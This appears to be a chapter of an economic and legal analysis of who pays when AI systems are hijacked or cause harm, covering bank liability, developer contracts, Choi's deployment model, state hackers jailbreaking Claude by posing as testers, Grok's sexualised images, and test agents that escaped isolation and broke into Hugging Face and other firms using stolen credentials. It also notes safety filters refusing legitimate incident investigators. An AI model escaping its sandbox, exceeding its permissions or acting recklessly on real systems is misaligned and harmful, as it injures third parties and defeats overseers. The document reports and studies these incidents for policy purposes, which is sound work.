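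She has a better chance of getting a refund from her bank. Under the Electronic Fund Transfer Act and Regulation E, which implements it, banks have to refund many unauthorised transfers. According to *Mitigating Risks for Banks, Fintech Companies and Payment Processors*, a transfer is unauthorised if someone other than the customer starts it without actual authority and the customer gets no benefit. That seems to describe the attack. But she gave the assistant her credentials. According to Goodwin's *Authorizing Agentic Payments* (2026), an alert from a law firm, the law then presumes that she authorised the payment, even if the assistant did something she never intended. She stays responsible unless she had already told the bank that the assistant no longer had authority, or the bank broke its own security procedures.

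Goodwin calls this question "largely settled", which seems too confident for a hijacked agent. The official commentary on Regulation E (*12 C.F.R. Supplement I to Part 205*) gives a family member as an example of someone a customer might authorize. A relative who overspends makes his own decision, whereas a hijacked assistant follows a criminal's instructions, so the customer's lawyer could argue that the criminal started the transfer. No court has yet ruled on agents under Regulation E, according to the website State of AI. The Consumer Bankers Association, which represents banks, itself says it is uncertain how existing protections apply to agents. Dickinson Bradshaw, another law firm, warned banks in *New Reg E Liability* (2026) that they might instead have to cover agents' mistakes.

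The terms of Citi, PNC and Citizens now make customers liable for what AI agents do with their accounts, according to Inteligencia's *AI Agent Liability* (2026). Wells Fargo took the same position in November 2026, as PYMNTS's *Wells Fargo Tells Customers They Are Responsible for AI Agents* (2026) reports. So when OpenAI sends a user to her bank, the bank may tell her that she is responsible for the agent.

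PYMNTS's *Panel Weighs Who Pays When AI Agents Exceed Consumers’ Instructions* (2026) reports that speakers at a payments conference discussed a problem for banks, which may see what a shopping agent spent but not what the shopper authorised. The agent's supplier can record both. The Future of Privacy Forum points out that such logs could help a company show that the user authorised the agent. So in a dispute, the user may depend on evidence held by a company that would rather not pay, much as British cash machine customers once did.

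She would have done better with a credit card. Mondaq's *Authorizing Agentic Payments*, a copy of the Goodwin alert, explains that the credit card rules also treat a payment as authorised if the agent merely appeared to have authority. But those rules let a customer dispute a purchase if she didn't accept the goods or the seller didn't deliver them as agreed. The table shows where the loss would probably end up.

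| What the attack took | Best route to a refund | Probable final payer |
|---|---|---|
| $2,000 by bank transfer | The bank, if the transfer counts as unauthorised | The user, on Goodwin's reading |
| $2,000 by credit card, for goods that never came | A dispute with the card issuer | The seller, its bank or the card issuer |
| A year of private messages | A claim against the supplier, up to its cap | The user |

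Two developments could shift some of these losses to card companies and AI developers. State of AI reports that American Express has launched Agent Purchase Protection, which suggests that at least one card company expects to attract customers by accepting part of the risk. AI companies are also moving into payments themselves, and OpenAI's terms mention a ChatGPT Wallet. CFPB's *Electronic Fund Transfers FAQs* explains that a company counts as a financial institution under Regulation E if it issues a means of access to accounts and agrees to provide electronic transfers. A developer whose wallet met that definition would take on a bank's duties over unauthorised payments, but nobody has a comparable duty to compensate her for the messages.

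### What deployers sign

The standard contracts of two leading developers give deployers little protection against a security failure, even though a deployer usually has more at stake than a single user. The table compares Anthropic's *Commercial Terms of Service* with the services agreement that OpenAI published in May 2025.

| | Anthropic | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Cap on what the developer pays | Fees for the previous 12 months | Payments for the previous 12 months |
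| Lost profits and other indirect losses | Excluded | Excluded, with exceptions that include OpenAI breaking its own security commitments |
| Lawsuits against the deployer that the developer covers | Intellectual property | Intellectual property |
| Lawsuits against the developer that the deployer covers | Those about its inputs and data, or about forbidden uses | Those about its applications and content, or about forbidden uses |
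| Deployer's duties | Answer for all activity on its account; decide where people should review output | Answer for all activity on its account; judge whether output is fit for its purpose |

ConductAtlas' *OpenAI Business Terms* shows that a version dated January 1, 2026 keeps the cap and the exclusion of indirect losses.

Before the cap matters, the deployer has to show that the developer broke a duty, which is hard when the developer provides the service "as is". OpenAI promises that its service will match its documentation, while Anthropic doesn't promise that its service will be free of errors. OpenAI also commits to a set of security measures. If it breaks that commitment, a deployer can claim indirect losses such as lost profits, but the twelve-month cap still applies unless OpenAI was grossly negligent or acted on purpose. Beta services get no protection, and OpenAI warns that they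 haven't had the same security measures or audits. Anthropic's terms also incorporate a separate data processing addendum.

Indemnities, which are promises to cover the cost of lawsuits, can leave the deployer worse off than having no contract. Suppose hidden text on a web page makes a deployer's agent harm a stranger, who sues the developer. Under OpenAI's agreement, the deployer must pay for the developer's defence and any damages, because the claim concerns the deployer's application. Anthropic's terms are less clear, but a web page that the agent passes to the model is arguably one of the deployer's "inputs". Neither company's liability cap applies to indemnities, so there is no limit on what the deployer might have to pay.

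The intellectual property indemnity shows that developers will sometimes accept a customer's risk, probably because the developer alone chose the training data and a customer can do little about a copyright claim. A deployer has more control over security, since it decides what the agent may access. But it didn't train the model to follow or ignore hidden instructions, so it has as little control over that behavior as it has over copyright risk.

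Liability caps are common in the AI industry and well beyond it. State of AI cites a finding by TermScout and Stanford's CodeX centre that 88% of AI vendors limit their own liability, while 33% offer an intellectual property indemnity and 17% promise that the product will match its documentation. ConductAtlas found limits on liability at 287 of the 352 online platforms it tracks. The caps can be very low. OpenAI's *Merchant Feed Terms of Service*, which apply to shops that supply the company with product data, cap total liability at $1,000.

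The effect on a developer's incentives depends on how the fees compare with the harm. Suppose 1,000 deployers each pay $30,000 a year, and one flaw would cost each of them $1 million. The total loss is $1 billion, but the developer would owe at most $30 million, a harm share of 3%. On the curve in the earlier worked example, it would spend about $0.8 million on prevention, compared with an ideal of $7.8 million. If damage to its reputation would also cost it another year of these customers' business, it would have $60 million at stake and would spend $2.2 million, still far below the ideal. The calculation assumes that every deployer could prove a breach, so it overstates the incentive the contract creates.

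A low liability cap can be a reasonable bargain. A developer that promised to cover $1 million for each customer would have to charge more, and a careful deployer might prefer the lower price. But the deployer can only judge that tradeoff if it has some idea of the risk it is accepting.

### Two thefts of customer data

The 2025 Drift theft is one of the best-documented cases of a supplier's failure harming its business customers. Drift is a marketing and chat tool that companies connect to their customer records. Its owner, Salesloft, was the supplier, and those companies were the deployers. Between March and June, intruders got into Salesloft's development platform and stole tokens, digital keys that let Drift into other systems without a password. According to McDermott's *Salesloft Drift supply chain attack leads to widespread data theft*, they used the tokens mostly between August 8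 and 18 to copy data from customers' accounts at Salesforce, which hosts sales and support records. Larsen, Lin and colleagues (2025) later warned in Google's report, *Widespread Data Theft Targets Salesforce Instances via Salesloft Drift*, that other systems connected to Drift were also at risk.

This was an ordinary theft of credentials, not a prompt injection, since the attackers didn't have to fool a chatbot. It is still relevant because companies give AI agents the same kind of standing access to their records.

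Hundreds of organisations had to clean up after the Salesloft Drift attack. Cyber Management Alliance's *Salesloft Drift Attack* describes victims replacing credentials and making public disclosures. The internet company Fastly disconnected Drift, reset its sessions, searched its logs and notified affected customers, according to *Companies affected by the widespread Salesloft Drift OAuth token compromise*. Fastly also advised customers to replace any credentials they had sent in support requests, so some of the work passed to them. No published account appears to report that Salesloft compensated its customers for this work.

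Salesloft suffered too. On August 20, it and Salesforce switched off every Drift integration, so the product lost much of its purpose. The research firm Forrester predicted in *The Implications Of Salesloft's Drift Data Breach* that customers would look harder at their suppliers' security. But it added that Salesloft's rivals only seemed safer, because every product that connects to customers' systems in this way has similar weaknesses. Customers who leave after a breach therefore hurt the supplier but may not be any safer themselves.

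The deployers also had some control over their own losses. BTW Media's *Salesforce’s Drift token campaign made OAuth consent an accountability boundary* explains that the harm depended on what each company stored and how much of it the tool could reach. Dynatrace, a software company, lost only business contact details. A company whose support records contained passwords gave the thieves a way into other systems.

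In the second case, people whose data allegedly leaked are trying to shift the loss to Salesforce through a class action. The suit concerns a separate breach in March 2025 that allegedly exposed the data of customers of Farmers Group, an insurer, according to TechNadu's *Salesloft Drift Breach Extends to Other Connected Systems, Salesforce Sued*. The case involves stored records, not an AI system, and an accusation doesn't establish who will pay. But it illustrates a weakness in relying on liability caps. An insurance customer who never signed a contract with Salesforce isn't bound by the limits in it, so a supplier can face claims from its customers' customers that its terms don't control.

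### How much authority should a deployer give an agent?

A deployer that expects to bear its own losses has to decide how widely to use AI and how much to spend on protecting it. Choi (2026), in *The Security Cost of Intelligence*, modelled the two decisions together. The model extends Gordon and Loeb's, in which the firm takes the threat as given, by letting the firm's own use of AI change both the chance of a breach and the damage. The firm's profit is

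π = (θ + μ)α − α²/2 − [α/(α + d)]·λαθ − d.

The firm chooses how broadly to deploy AI (α) and how much to spend on defence (d). The AI's capability is θ, and μ measures how well the firm is organised to use it. The first term is the value of the deployment, and α²/2 is the cost of reorganising work around it, which grows faster the further deployment goes. The chance of a breach is α/(α + d), which rises with deployment because each new agent or connection gives attackers another way in. The damage from a breach is λαθ, where λ is larger the worse the firm's systems are at containing it.

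In Choi's model, capability affects the damage only through what Choi calls authority exposure, which is the access to data, reach into the firm's work and power to act that come with an AI system. Choi assumes that a firm whose controls lag behind gives a system authority in direct proportion to its capability, θ.

To solve it, hold α fixed and find the best d. Another dollar of defence is worth spending until λθα²/(α + d)² = 1, which gives d = α(√(λθ) − 1). This holds when λθ is above 1; below that, defence isn't worth buying. Putting this value of d back into the profit gives

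π = [θ + μ + 1 − 2√(λθ)]α − α²/2,

and the best deployment is therefore

α = θ + μ + 1 − 2√(λθ).

When θ rises slightly, the first part of this expression rises by the same amount, and the last part lowers the total by √(λ/θ) times that amount. Deployment therefore falls as AI improves while θ is below λ, and rises after that. The next table uses λ = 4 and μ = 6. Its last row shows deployment for a firm that keeps authority at its starting level as the system improves.

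| | θ = 1 | θ = 4 | θ = 9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deployment | 4 | 3 | 4 |
| Spending on defence | 4 | 9 | 20 |
| Chance of a breach | 50% | 25% | 17% |
| Profit | 8 | 4.5 | 8 |
| Deployment with authority held constant | 4 | 7 | 12 |

When capability rises from 1 to 4, the firm deploys less, spends more than twice as much on defence and earns little more than half the profit. It would do better to keep the old system, a situation that Choi calls the sandboxing trap. Even a system nine times as capable as the first earns the firm no more. This result depends entirely on permissions. In the last row, the firm can use a better system without giving it more authority, and deploys it much more widely.

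Choi treats the link between capability and authority as a condition under which the result holds, not as a fact about firms, and notes that no existing data measure it on a large scale. Surveys quoted in the paper suggest that controls are loose. The Cloud Security Alliance found in 2026 that 74% of organisations give AI agents more privileges than necessary and only 22% apply access controls consistently. IBM found that 97% of organisations reporting an AI-related security incident lacked proper access controls for AI. We can't conclude from this alone that missing controls caused the incidents, since organisations without incidents may lack them just as often.

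The example above is also severe. Choi's illustration uses λ = 0.71 for retail and 2 for healthcare, based on IBM's estimates of breach costs, with the average breach set at 1. Deployment can fall as capability rises only when λ is above 1, so which industries the problem affects depends on where the average is set. Choi acknowledges this and treats the values as a ranking. The model also assumes that attackers don't respond to what the firm does, that AI doesn't help with defence, that λ stays fixed and that no rival pressures the firm to upgrade. The last assumption may matter most, because a firm that fears falling behind might adopt a system that it would refuse in the model.

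The model also covers losses outside the firm. Suppose that for every dollar the firm loses in a breach, customers and other outsiders lose e dollars. The best choice for society is then the one the firm would make if λ were (1 + e)λ. With e = 1.25 and θ = 1, the best deployment for society is 1 + 6 + 1 − 2√9 = 2, but the firm, which bears 44% of the total loss, still chooses 4.

| θ = 1, e = 1.25 | Deployment | Spending on defence | Firm's profit | Outsiders' loss | Net benefit |
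|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Firm decides alone | 4 | 4 | 8 | 10 | −2 |
| Best for society | 2 | 4 | 5.3 | 3.3 | 2 |
| Regulator limits deployment only | 1.5 | 1.5 | 4.9 | 3.8 | 1.1 |

The firm spends as much on defence as society would want but spreads it over twice as much AI. It makes a profit of 8 while imposing a loss of 10 on others, so society would be better off if it used no AI. A regulator that could limit deployment but not control defence would have to set the limit below 2, because the firm would also cut its defence spending. Choi therefore prefers rules that reduce the damage from a breach, such as restrictions on what an AI system can access.

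### Is contract enough?

The best argument for leaving these losses to contract is that deployers control permissions and know how much they would lose in a breach. A developer can't tell whether an agent handles restaurant bookings or payroll. If the developer had to reimburse every loss, deployers would have little reason to be careful. In the example with θ = 1, ignoring outsiders, a fully reimbursed firm would raise its deployment from 4 to 7 and spend nothing on defence. The AI would then be worth 24.5 to the firm and cause losses of 28, for a net loss of 3.5 instead of a gain of 8.

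That argument covers only the part of the risk that deployers control. Choi's model doesn't include a developer, so it can't show what would happen if someone could also make the AI harder to hijack. A deployer can't retrain the model or easily find out how often it obeys hidden instructions. OpenAI gives business customers an independent audit report on request once a year, but those audits evaluate the company's security policies, procedures and controls, not how often the model obeys hidden instructions.

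Bargaining power is just as uneven. A bank can ask for test results, a higher cap and a promise to cover leaks, and if it accepts the standard terms instead, it has probably decided that the service is worth buying on those terms. A small travel agency accepts the terms by clicking a button, and Anthropic can change its terms on 30 days' notice. The survey evidence on loose permissions means that deployers could prevent many losses cheaply, which favours leaving the losses with them. But it also means that bearing the losses hasn't yet made them do so, perhaps because few have suffered a serious one.

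Contracts seem adequate for large deployers when losses stay inside the firm. They work less well for small deployers, who can limit permissions but can't change the model, and least well for users. The user in the example could neither see the attack nor negotiate with the supplier or the bank. PYMNTS's *Regulators Take Closer Look at Banks' Agentic AI Policies* (2026) reports that American regulators are examining whether banks are unfairly trying to hold customers liable for their agents. If banks had to refund these payments, they would have a reason to demand better records and safeguards from agent suppliers. A large bank would also have more leverage than any single customer, because it can refuse to deal with an agent.

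## What happens when the loss falls on third parties?

When an AI security failure harms a stranger, her loss is a pure externality. She never bought the product, so she can't switch to a safer one or hold out for better terms, and unlike a large bank, she can't protect herself by refusing to deal with the supplier's agent. She often can't find out which model was involved.

In the harm-share model, a large enough total harm can make a developer take care even if it bears only a small share, but a developer that bears none of the harm spends nothing on care, whether the flaw could cost strangers a thousand dollars or a billion.

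A developer may even have a reason to remove a safeguard it already has. Suppose a filter for suspicious requests prevents $1 million of fraud against strangers each year, but also refuses some lawful requests, which costs the developer $50,000 in lost business. A developer that looked only at its own accounts would switch the filter off. Customers want safeguards that keep their own assistants from being hijacked, but they object to a filter that refuses their lawful requests.

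### Users who attack strangers

In November 2025, Anthropic announced that a group it believed to be sponsored by the Chinese state had used Claude for espionage. Paul, Weiss' *Anthropic disrupts first documented case of large-scale AI-orchestrated cyberattack* explains that the attackers got past Claude's safeguards by posing as a security firm doing defensive tests. Claude then carried out 80 to 90% of the operation by itself. The group targeted about 30 organisations, including technology companies, banks, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) confirms only a handful of successful intrusions.

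Anthropic has disclosed similar cases before and since.

| Disclosed | What the attackers did | Organisations attacked |
|---|---|---|
| August 2025 | Stole data and threatened to publish it | At least 17 |
| November 2025 | Espionage for the Chinese state | About 30, with a handful breached |
| September 2026 | Espionage aligned with Russia | More than 20 |

*Anthropic Foils AI-Powered Cybercrime Spree*, in MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East, reports that the extortion scheme's victims included hospitals, emergency services and religious institutions, and that some demands reached half a million dollars. The demands don't measure what victims paid or what the clean-up cost. The September report also covers breaches by people linked to the criminal group ShinyHunters, and it describes a group of Chinese undergraduates who produced tools for break-ins. CyberScoop concludes from the report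 that AI has removed the skill advantage state hackers once had over lone criminals.

Ordinary cyberattacks give some idea of how much victims could lose. In *Who Pays?*, an analysis for the think tank CSIS, Surnow notes that the fuel company Colonial Pipeline paid a $4.4 million ransom in 2021. A 2017 data breach cost the credit bureau Equifax $221.5 million in the short term and at least $575 million more in legal settlements. Surnow expects small firms to suffer most from AI-assisted attacks. Criminals seeking a big ransom prefer rich targets, but those targets can afford the best defences, and developers have given them first access to the strongest defensive models.

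Anthropic owed these victims nothing by contract, and Surnow writes that it escaped repercussions for the 2025 espionage. It still investigated, banned the accounts and passed technical details to the authorities and other companies. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes operations it disrupted over eight months in seven areas of harm, from surveillance to biological misuse. So Anthropic has some incentive to act besides contracts. These reports don't show how strong that incentive is, because they cover only the attacks Anthropic caught. They are also good publicity, since readers learn that Anthropic is vigilant and Claude is powerful.

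### Sexualised images made with Grok

Grok is the chatbot made by Elon Musk's xAI, which also owns the social network X. In the last days of 2025, X users began replying to women's photographs by asking Grok to show the women in bikinis or transparent clothing. Grok posted the resulting images publicly, and some of them showed children. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, estimated from a sample that Grok produced about three million sexualised images in eleven days, but it couldn't tell how many were altered photographs of real people.

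Many of the women had some connection to the company through their accounts on X, but this did little to help them. A woman who deleted her account would only have stopped seeing the pictures, because anyone with a photograph of her could still upload it.

Musk first put the responsibility on users, warning that those who made illegal content would face the consequences. On January 9, 2026, X limited Grok's image generation in replies to paying subscribers. This reduced the number of images and made the people who created them easier to identify, but it kept the feature for X's most valuable customers. Indonesia and Malaysia blocked Grok that weekend. The British regulator Ofcom opened an investigation on January 12, and California's attorney general announced another on January 14. Hours later, X said that Grok would stop editing photographs of real people to show them in revealing clothing,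 even for subscribers.

The order of events suggests that government pressure prompted the change. X held out through nearly two weeks of terrible publicity, then made the change within days of losing two national markets and facing official investigations. We can't fully separate the two causes, because the publicity led the governments to act. The change was also incomplete. Reuters journalists who tested the chatbot in early February found that it would still make sexualised pictures of people, even when told that the person had not agreed. Laws aimed at "nudification" tools came later.

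### The Hugging Face breach

In July 2026, OpenAI's AI agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. No malicious user was involved. OpenAI was testing how well its models could hack on a set of difficult exercises, and had reduced the safeguards that normally make them refuse such work. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) explains that the company had meant to isolate the agents from the internet and, in most cases, from one another, but the agents got around both restrictions.

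The agents then searched outside services for answers to the exercises, and some settled on Hugging Face as a likely source. They used stolen credentials to get in, ran code on dozens of servers, and took more credentials and a limited amount of private data. Hugging Face's chief executive, Clément Delangue, counted about 17,000 actions in four and a half days (CBS News, *Hugging Face CEO Clément Delangue on "Face the Nation with Margaret Brennan"*, 2026). An internal research model did most of the damage, and agents running GPT-5.6 Sol also took part. OpenAI later found that most of the agents already had the answer they needed. They kept going because they wrongly expected the marking to require more, so the break-in didn't raise their scores.

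Hugging Face detected the intrusion itself. When it published its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) on July 16, it knew that AI agents had attacked it, but not whose they were or which model they used. OpenAI made the connection on July 20 and announced it the next day in a statement (OpenAI, 2026). It later updated the statement to add that the agents had also used accounts on four other services. If a company that specialises in AI models couldn't identify the one that attacked it, an ordinary business has very little chance of identifying its attacker.

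Hugging Face did the clean-up, with staff working around the clock to close the flaws, rebuild the compromised machines and replace credentials. The company also hired outside forensic specialists. It advised its users to replace their access tokens and check their accounts, which gave many people a little extra work. Fortune's *Hugging Face goes from a scrappy startup named after an emoji* (2026) puts the platform's individual users at 18 million.

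Hugging Face has not published an estimate of its losses. The $4 million to $15 million often reported in news stories is an outside estimate of what OpenAI spent on its own investigation. Forlini (2026), in *The Hugging Face hack is now a PR crisis*, got it from three experts, who based it on OpenAI's statement that it had used three million hours of processor time. She adds that OpenAI may have taken the money from its research budget.

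OpenAI joined the forensic work and gave Hugging Face access to its security models. Delangue also asked for the full records of what the agents did and for $100 million of computing power, to support cyber defence across Hugging Face's community. By late July, OpenAI had not publicly agreed to either request, according to eWeek's *Hugging Face Seeks OpenAI Agent Traces and $100M*. TechSpot reports that Delangue made these requests instead of going to court. But an advocacy group later sued OpenAI, accusing it of "externalizing the harms" of its decisions (Lotz, 2026, *OpenAI hit with landmark lawsuit following Hugging Face hack*).

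Hugging Face was more fortunate than most victims, since few companies could have put as much pressure on OpenAI. It had its own AI specialists and a chief executive whom television programmes wanted to interview, and within weeks it had agreed to sell itself to Nvidia for $13 billion.

### Why did OpenAI leave the test unguarded?

OpenAI called the breach a "warning shot" and wrote that it should never have happened. The company had earlier warnings. In late May, an internal team saw agents exchanging messages and reaching the internet. On June 27, a monitoring tool flagged suspicious activity, but the staff on call decided the test didn't need to stop, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026).

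When OpenAI repeated the exercises with the instructions and software it already used in the public ChatGPT, its models' tendency to attack infrastructure could fall more than a hundredfold. OpenAI also already had a system that monitors a model's written reasoning, but it wasn't running on these tests. OpenAI believes the current version would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents got into Hugging Face.

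This looks like what the harm-share model predicts, with more safeguards where customers might be harmed than where third parties might be. OpenAI had a reason for part of the gap, since refusals would have spoiled its measurement of how well the model could hack. But that doesn't explain the lack of monitoring, because OpenAI could have monitored the agents without changing what they did.

Self-interest doesn't explain the failure to monitor the test well either, because OpenAI was one of the victims. During the same episode, the agents took full control of one of its research clusters. A purely selfish company would have monitored the test to protect itself. It seems more likely that OpenAI misjudged where the danger was. It had concentrated its monitoring on the training runs and internal uses it considered riskiest, and a sealed test didn't seem to be one of them.

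The changes since then have delayed training and required more computing power. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes stronger isolation for risky work and a two-week pause in one kind of training for the company's newest models. OpenAI's largest planned training run was still on hold in late August. The company now monitors all training and testing in which its more capable models use tools, which adds roughly a fifth to the computing power that work uses. If staff can't show within 30 minutes that a serious alert is false, they are supposed to pause the activity.

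### Victims who never noticed

OpenAI's disclosure led Anthropic to review its records of 141,006 test runs. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports three cases in which Claude models had broken into real organisations. Anthropic had told the models that they were in a simulation without internet access, but an error in a partner's test environment had left them connected. In one case, a real company had the same name as the fictional target. In another, Claude published malicious software that ran on 15 real systems, one of which belonged to a security company.

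A later search found a fourth incident, from January 2026. In a September follow-up, Anthropic added that the model in the first of these cases had also deleted some of the company's records. It also corrected its July explanation, which had described the incidents as closer to operational failures in which the models reasonably mistook real systems for simulated ones. Anthropic now thinks the models were reckless and interpreted the evidence in a way that justified continuing. It deserves credit for correcting itself in public, but the victims had to rely on the company that harmed them to explain why it happened.

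A developer's harm share depends on somebody finding out, and the two organisations that Anthropic was able to reach in July had not detected anything. Suppose a public scandal would cost a developer twice what the victims lost, but only one incident in ten becomes public. The developer's expected loss is then a fifth of the harm, which in the earlier example was too little to make it spend anything on prevention.

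Meta disclosed a similar break-in on August 5. It attributed the incident to a misconfiguration by Irregular, the outside testing company Anthropic had also used (The Star, *Meta AI model hacks another company during testing*, 2026). A person familiar with the matter told Mann that the model had changed the victim's internal systems (*A Meta AI Model Hacked Another Company During Cybersecurity Testing*). Meta wouldn't give further details, WUWM (2026) reports. Google has since made a similar disclosure.

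Profit can't fully explain these incidents. On August 4 the UK AI Security Institute, a government body with no product to sell, reported that a Claude model had taken unauthorised actions on the live internet during one of the institute's tests.

### What incentive is left?

None of these companies had a contractual reason to protect strangers, yet several spent heavily on doing so, at least after an incident. An obvious possible reason is reputation. OpenAI was preparing to go public, and Forlini expected its handling of the breach to affect the share price. Investors may care about harm to strangers even when customers don't, because a company that loses control of its agents once might do so again at greater cost.

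Customers had less reason to react, because OpenAI could truthfully tell them that the breach had not affected their data or service. A reputation for dangerous models may even attract business. Surnow observes that demand for Claude boomed after Anthropic announced Mythos, a model so good at finding software flaws that the company restricted access to it. Meta released a preview of a new coding agent on the same day it disclosed its break-in.

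Fear of regulation clearly influenced X, because governments could block its product. The companies whose agents escaped faced a vaguer threat. Blunt Rochester (2026), a US senator, wrote to Meta's chief executive to question the company's safeguards. According to *OpenAI tightens controls on its new model over cybersecurity risks* (Office of Representative Lieu, 2026), lawmakers also stepped up work on an "AI Kill Switch" bill that would let the government order companies to slow or shut down dangerous models.

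Other officials sounded more relaxed. Tucker (2026) reports in *Autonomous AI hacks raise thorny questions of legal accountability* that the FBI's director suggested the bureau would pursue people who build models to commit crimes, and that President Trump resisted calls for more oversight. Companies may still act early to head off stricter rules. Anthropic stopped all its hacking tests on the day it first saw signs of trouble, a week before it told the public, but conscience could explain that decision as well as fear of regulation could.

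Staff can also press a company to protect third parties. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) says that many of the company's employees and some of its senior leaders signed a letter calling for developers to coordinate the pace of AI progress. But employees can act only on what they know. At OpenAI, the leaders who handled a related security problem in early July didn't realise that the agents' message exchange existed, although one team had seen it in May. After the breach, a former employee told Forlini that his friends at the company had become tight-lipped about it.

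Published commitments have the best single piece of evidence in their favour. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework sets out dangerous levels of ability and what the company must do when a model reaches them. *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (Axios, 2026) reports that in August OpenAI couldn't rule out "critical" hacking ability in Astra, an unreleased model, and slowed its development as the framework required. Astra had not taken part in the breach, and OpenAI told reporters that its new safeguards were "not a direct reaction to Hugging Face specifically" (Forlini, *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks*, 2026). If so, a commitment made in advance slowed a valuable product before it had hurt anyone. However, the breach had happened only weeks earlier, so it is hard to believe it had no influence.

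A company can also rewrite its promises. In February 2026, Anthropic replaced hard commitments in its own framework with goals that it calls "nonbinding but publicly-declared", according to a news report reposted by The Greek Courier (2026). It argued that if one developer paused while others pressed on, those with the weakest protections would set the pace. This resembles the problem facing Kunreuther and Heal's firms, for which protection is worth buying only if others buy it too. The argument also suits a company that would rather not pause. According to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026), by August OpenAI was pausing, while Anthropic was saying that its most capable models didn't need a pause if it followed the safeguards in a 186-page report.

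### Safeguards that developers paid for themselves

Much of what developers spend on security protects both third parties and the developer. Anthropic made a large sacrifice of this kind while competing with other developers. In April 2026, three months before it discovered the break-ins, it moved roughly 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy, and paused work on most new features. It also froze changes to its training environments for about a month and found problems in more than 10% of them.

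The work fit the pattern that the harm-share model would predict. Anthropic was worried about attackers stealing its model weights and about agents loose in its own systems, so it restricted access to weights and customer data and strengthened its computing clusters. It acknowledges that this work did not cover tests, especially those run by outside partners, where its models were harming strangers. As with OpenAI, an honest mistake about where the danger lay could explain this, but a company is more likely to discover a mistake that harms itself.

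Restricting a product is better evidence of concern for outsiders, because the developer gives up revenue. Anthropic at first let only about fifty organisations use Mythos, and later about 200. Surnow thinks this greatly reduced its customer base. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* likewise says that the company must be able to stop malicious users from attacking well-defended systems with Astra, and to detect and contain harmful actions by the model itself.

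### The case against burdening toolmakers

We don't usually hold the makers of general-purpose tools liable for their customers' crimes. Surnow draws a comparison with gun manufacturers, which American law generally protects from liability for shootings unless they knowingly break the rules on sales. A locksmith's supplier can't tell which customers are burglars, and if it had to pay for every burglary, honest locksmiths would pay more for their tools.

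The comparison with gun makers is weaker for a model that runs on the developer's own computers. A gun maker can't watch what its customer does with the gun or disable it during a crime. Anthropic can do something like both with Claude, and did so when it banned the spies' accounts. The comparison works better for a model that people download and run themselves. It doesn't apply at all to the Hugging Face breach, because OpenAI was using the tool itself.

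Safeguards can also hurt the people they are meant to protect. When Hugging Face tried to analyse the attack with leading commercial models, it had to submit the attackers' commands, and the models' safeguards blocked the requests because they couldn't distinguish an investigator from an attacker. The company instead ran GLM-5.2, a Chinese model that anyone can download, on its own machines. Delangue concludes that open models make the world safer, though his company's business is hosting them and nobody can withdraw an open model from a criminal. Still, Hugging Face's experience shows that a filter's false alarms can delay a third party's response to an attack, and a count of annoyed customers would not include that harm.

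The strongest AI models may help defenders more than attackers if defenders get them first. Mozilla used an early version of Mythos to find and repair 271 flaws in its Firefox browser before the public could use the model. *The Oracle's Gambit* (Landolt, Lorenz and colleagues, 2026) uses mathematics to analyze the choice of whether to give defenders early access. A defender has to find a flaw, write a repair, test it, release it and wait for users to install it. An attacker only has to find the flaw and work out how to exploit it, or work backwards from the repair. If both sides get a better AI model on the same day, both speed up, but the attacker still has fewer steps to complete. If defenders get it first, they can finish some repairs while attackers are still using the older model.

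Landolt and colleagues find that giving defenders early access works better than immediate release or no release. They relied partly on a panel of language models to estimate the models' abilities, so the direction of the result is more reliable than its size. They also assume that the developer counts the defenders' welfare as part of its own payoff and weighs it against the cost of delay.

The length of the delay depends heavily on that assumption. Suppose a head start of w weeks prevents 100·(1 − e^(−w/4)) million dollars of harm, and each week of delay costs the developer $5 million. A developer that cared about the harm as much as its victims do would wait about 6.4 weeks, until the harm prevented per additional week, 25·e^(−w/4) million dollars, fell to $5 million. One that gave the harm 40% of that weight would wait about 2.8 weeks. At 20% or less, it would release the model to everyone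 immediately.

Defenders can at least pay for a head start because, unlike most future victims, they know who they are. A developer could sell them early access to recover some of the cost of the delay. For small firms, Surnow suggests that the developer or a trusted company scan their systems for flaws without handing over the model. Without something like this, the market would serve banks and software companies first, and a dentist's office with an old server would get its repairs late, if at all.

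## Which party should be liable when several could have prevented the harm?

The attacker is most to blame for an attack and would be legally liable for the whole loss. But victims rarely find him, and if they do, he has often spent the money or lives outside their courts' jurisdiction. Unless someone else is also liable, strangers to a company have only its conscience and its fear of bad publicity to protect them. Often the developer, the deployer and sometimes the user could each have stopped the attack. Economists have a method for choosing among such parties, although they developed it for accidents, which have no attacker.

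### The cheapest cost avoider

In *The Costs of Accidents* (1970), the legal scholar Guido Calabresi argued that a loss should fall on the "cheapest cost avoider", the party that could have prevented it at the lowest cost. The advantage of this rule is that nobody in government has to know the best precaution, because the party that faces the loss will look for one and use it if it costs less than the harm.

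Suppose 50 deployers have built agents on a model that tends to follow hidden instructions. Each deployer's agent has a 10% chance of suffering an attack that costs strangers $2 million, so the expected harm is $0.2 million per deployer and $10 million in all. The developer can retrain the model for $2 million. Each deployer could get the same protection from a filter for $0.1 million, or $5 million in all. The developer should be liable, because if the deployers were liable and acted separately, each would buy a filter, and together they would spend $3 million more than necessary. With fewer than 20 deployers, the filters would be cheaper than retraining, so the answer depends on how many deployers use the model.

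Now suppose the flaw is excessive permissions. The deployers should be liable, because each can correct the permissions it granted for $10,000, or $500,000 for all of them. The developer can't see what access any deployer has granted, so it could only restrict every agent, including those that need the access, or pay the damages and raise its fees.

| Flaw | Developer's cost | Cost to all 50 deployers | Cheapest cost avoider |
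|---|---|---|---|
| The model obeys hidden instructions | $2 million | $5 million | Developer |
| Agents have excessive permissions | Can't see the problem | $0.5 million | Deployers |

A flaw in the model and overly broad permissions can each lead to the same event, such as an agent sending fraudulent invoices to strangers, and many real attacks need both. Shavell (2005), in *Liability for Accidents*, notes that the idea of a cheapest avoider assumes either party can prevent the accident alone with a single step. When the best protection combines retraining the model with tightening its permissions, the law needs a rule that gives both parties a reason to act.

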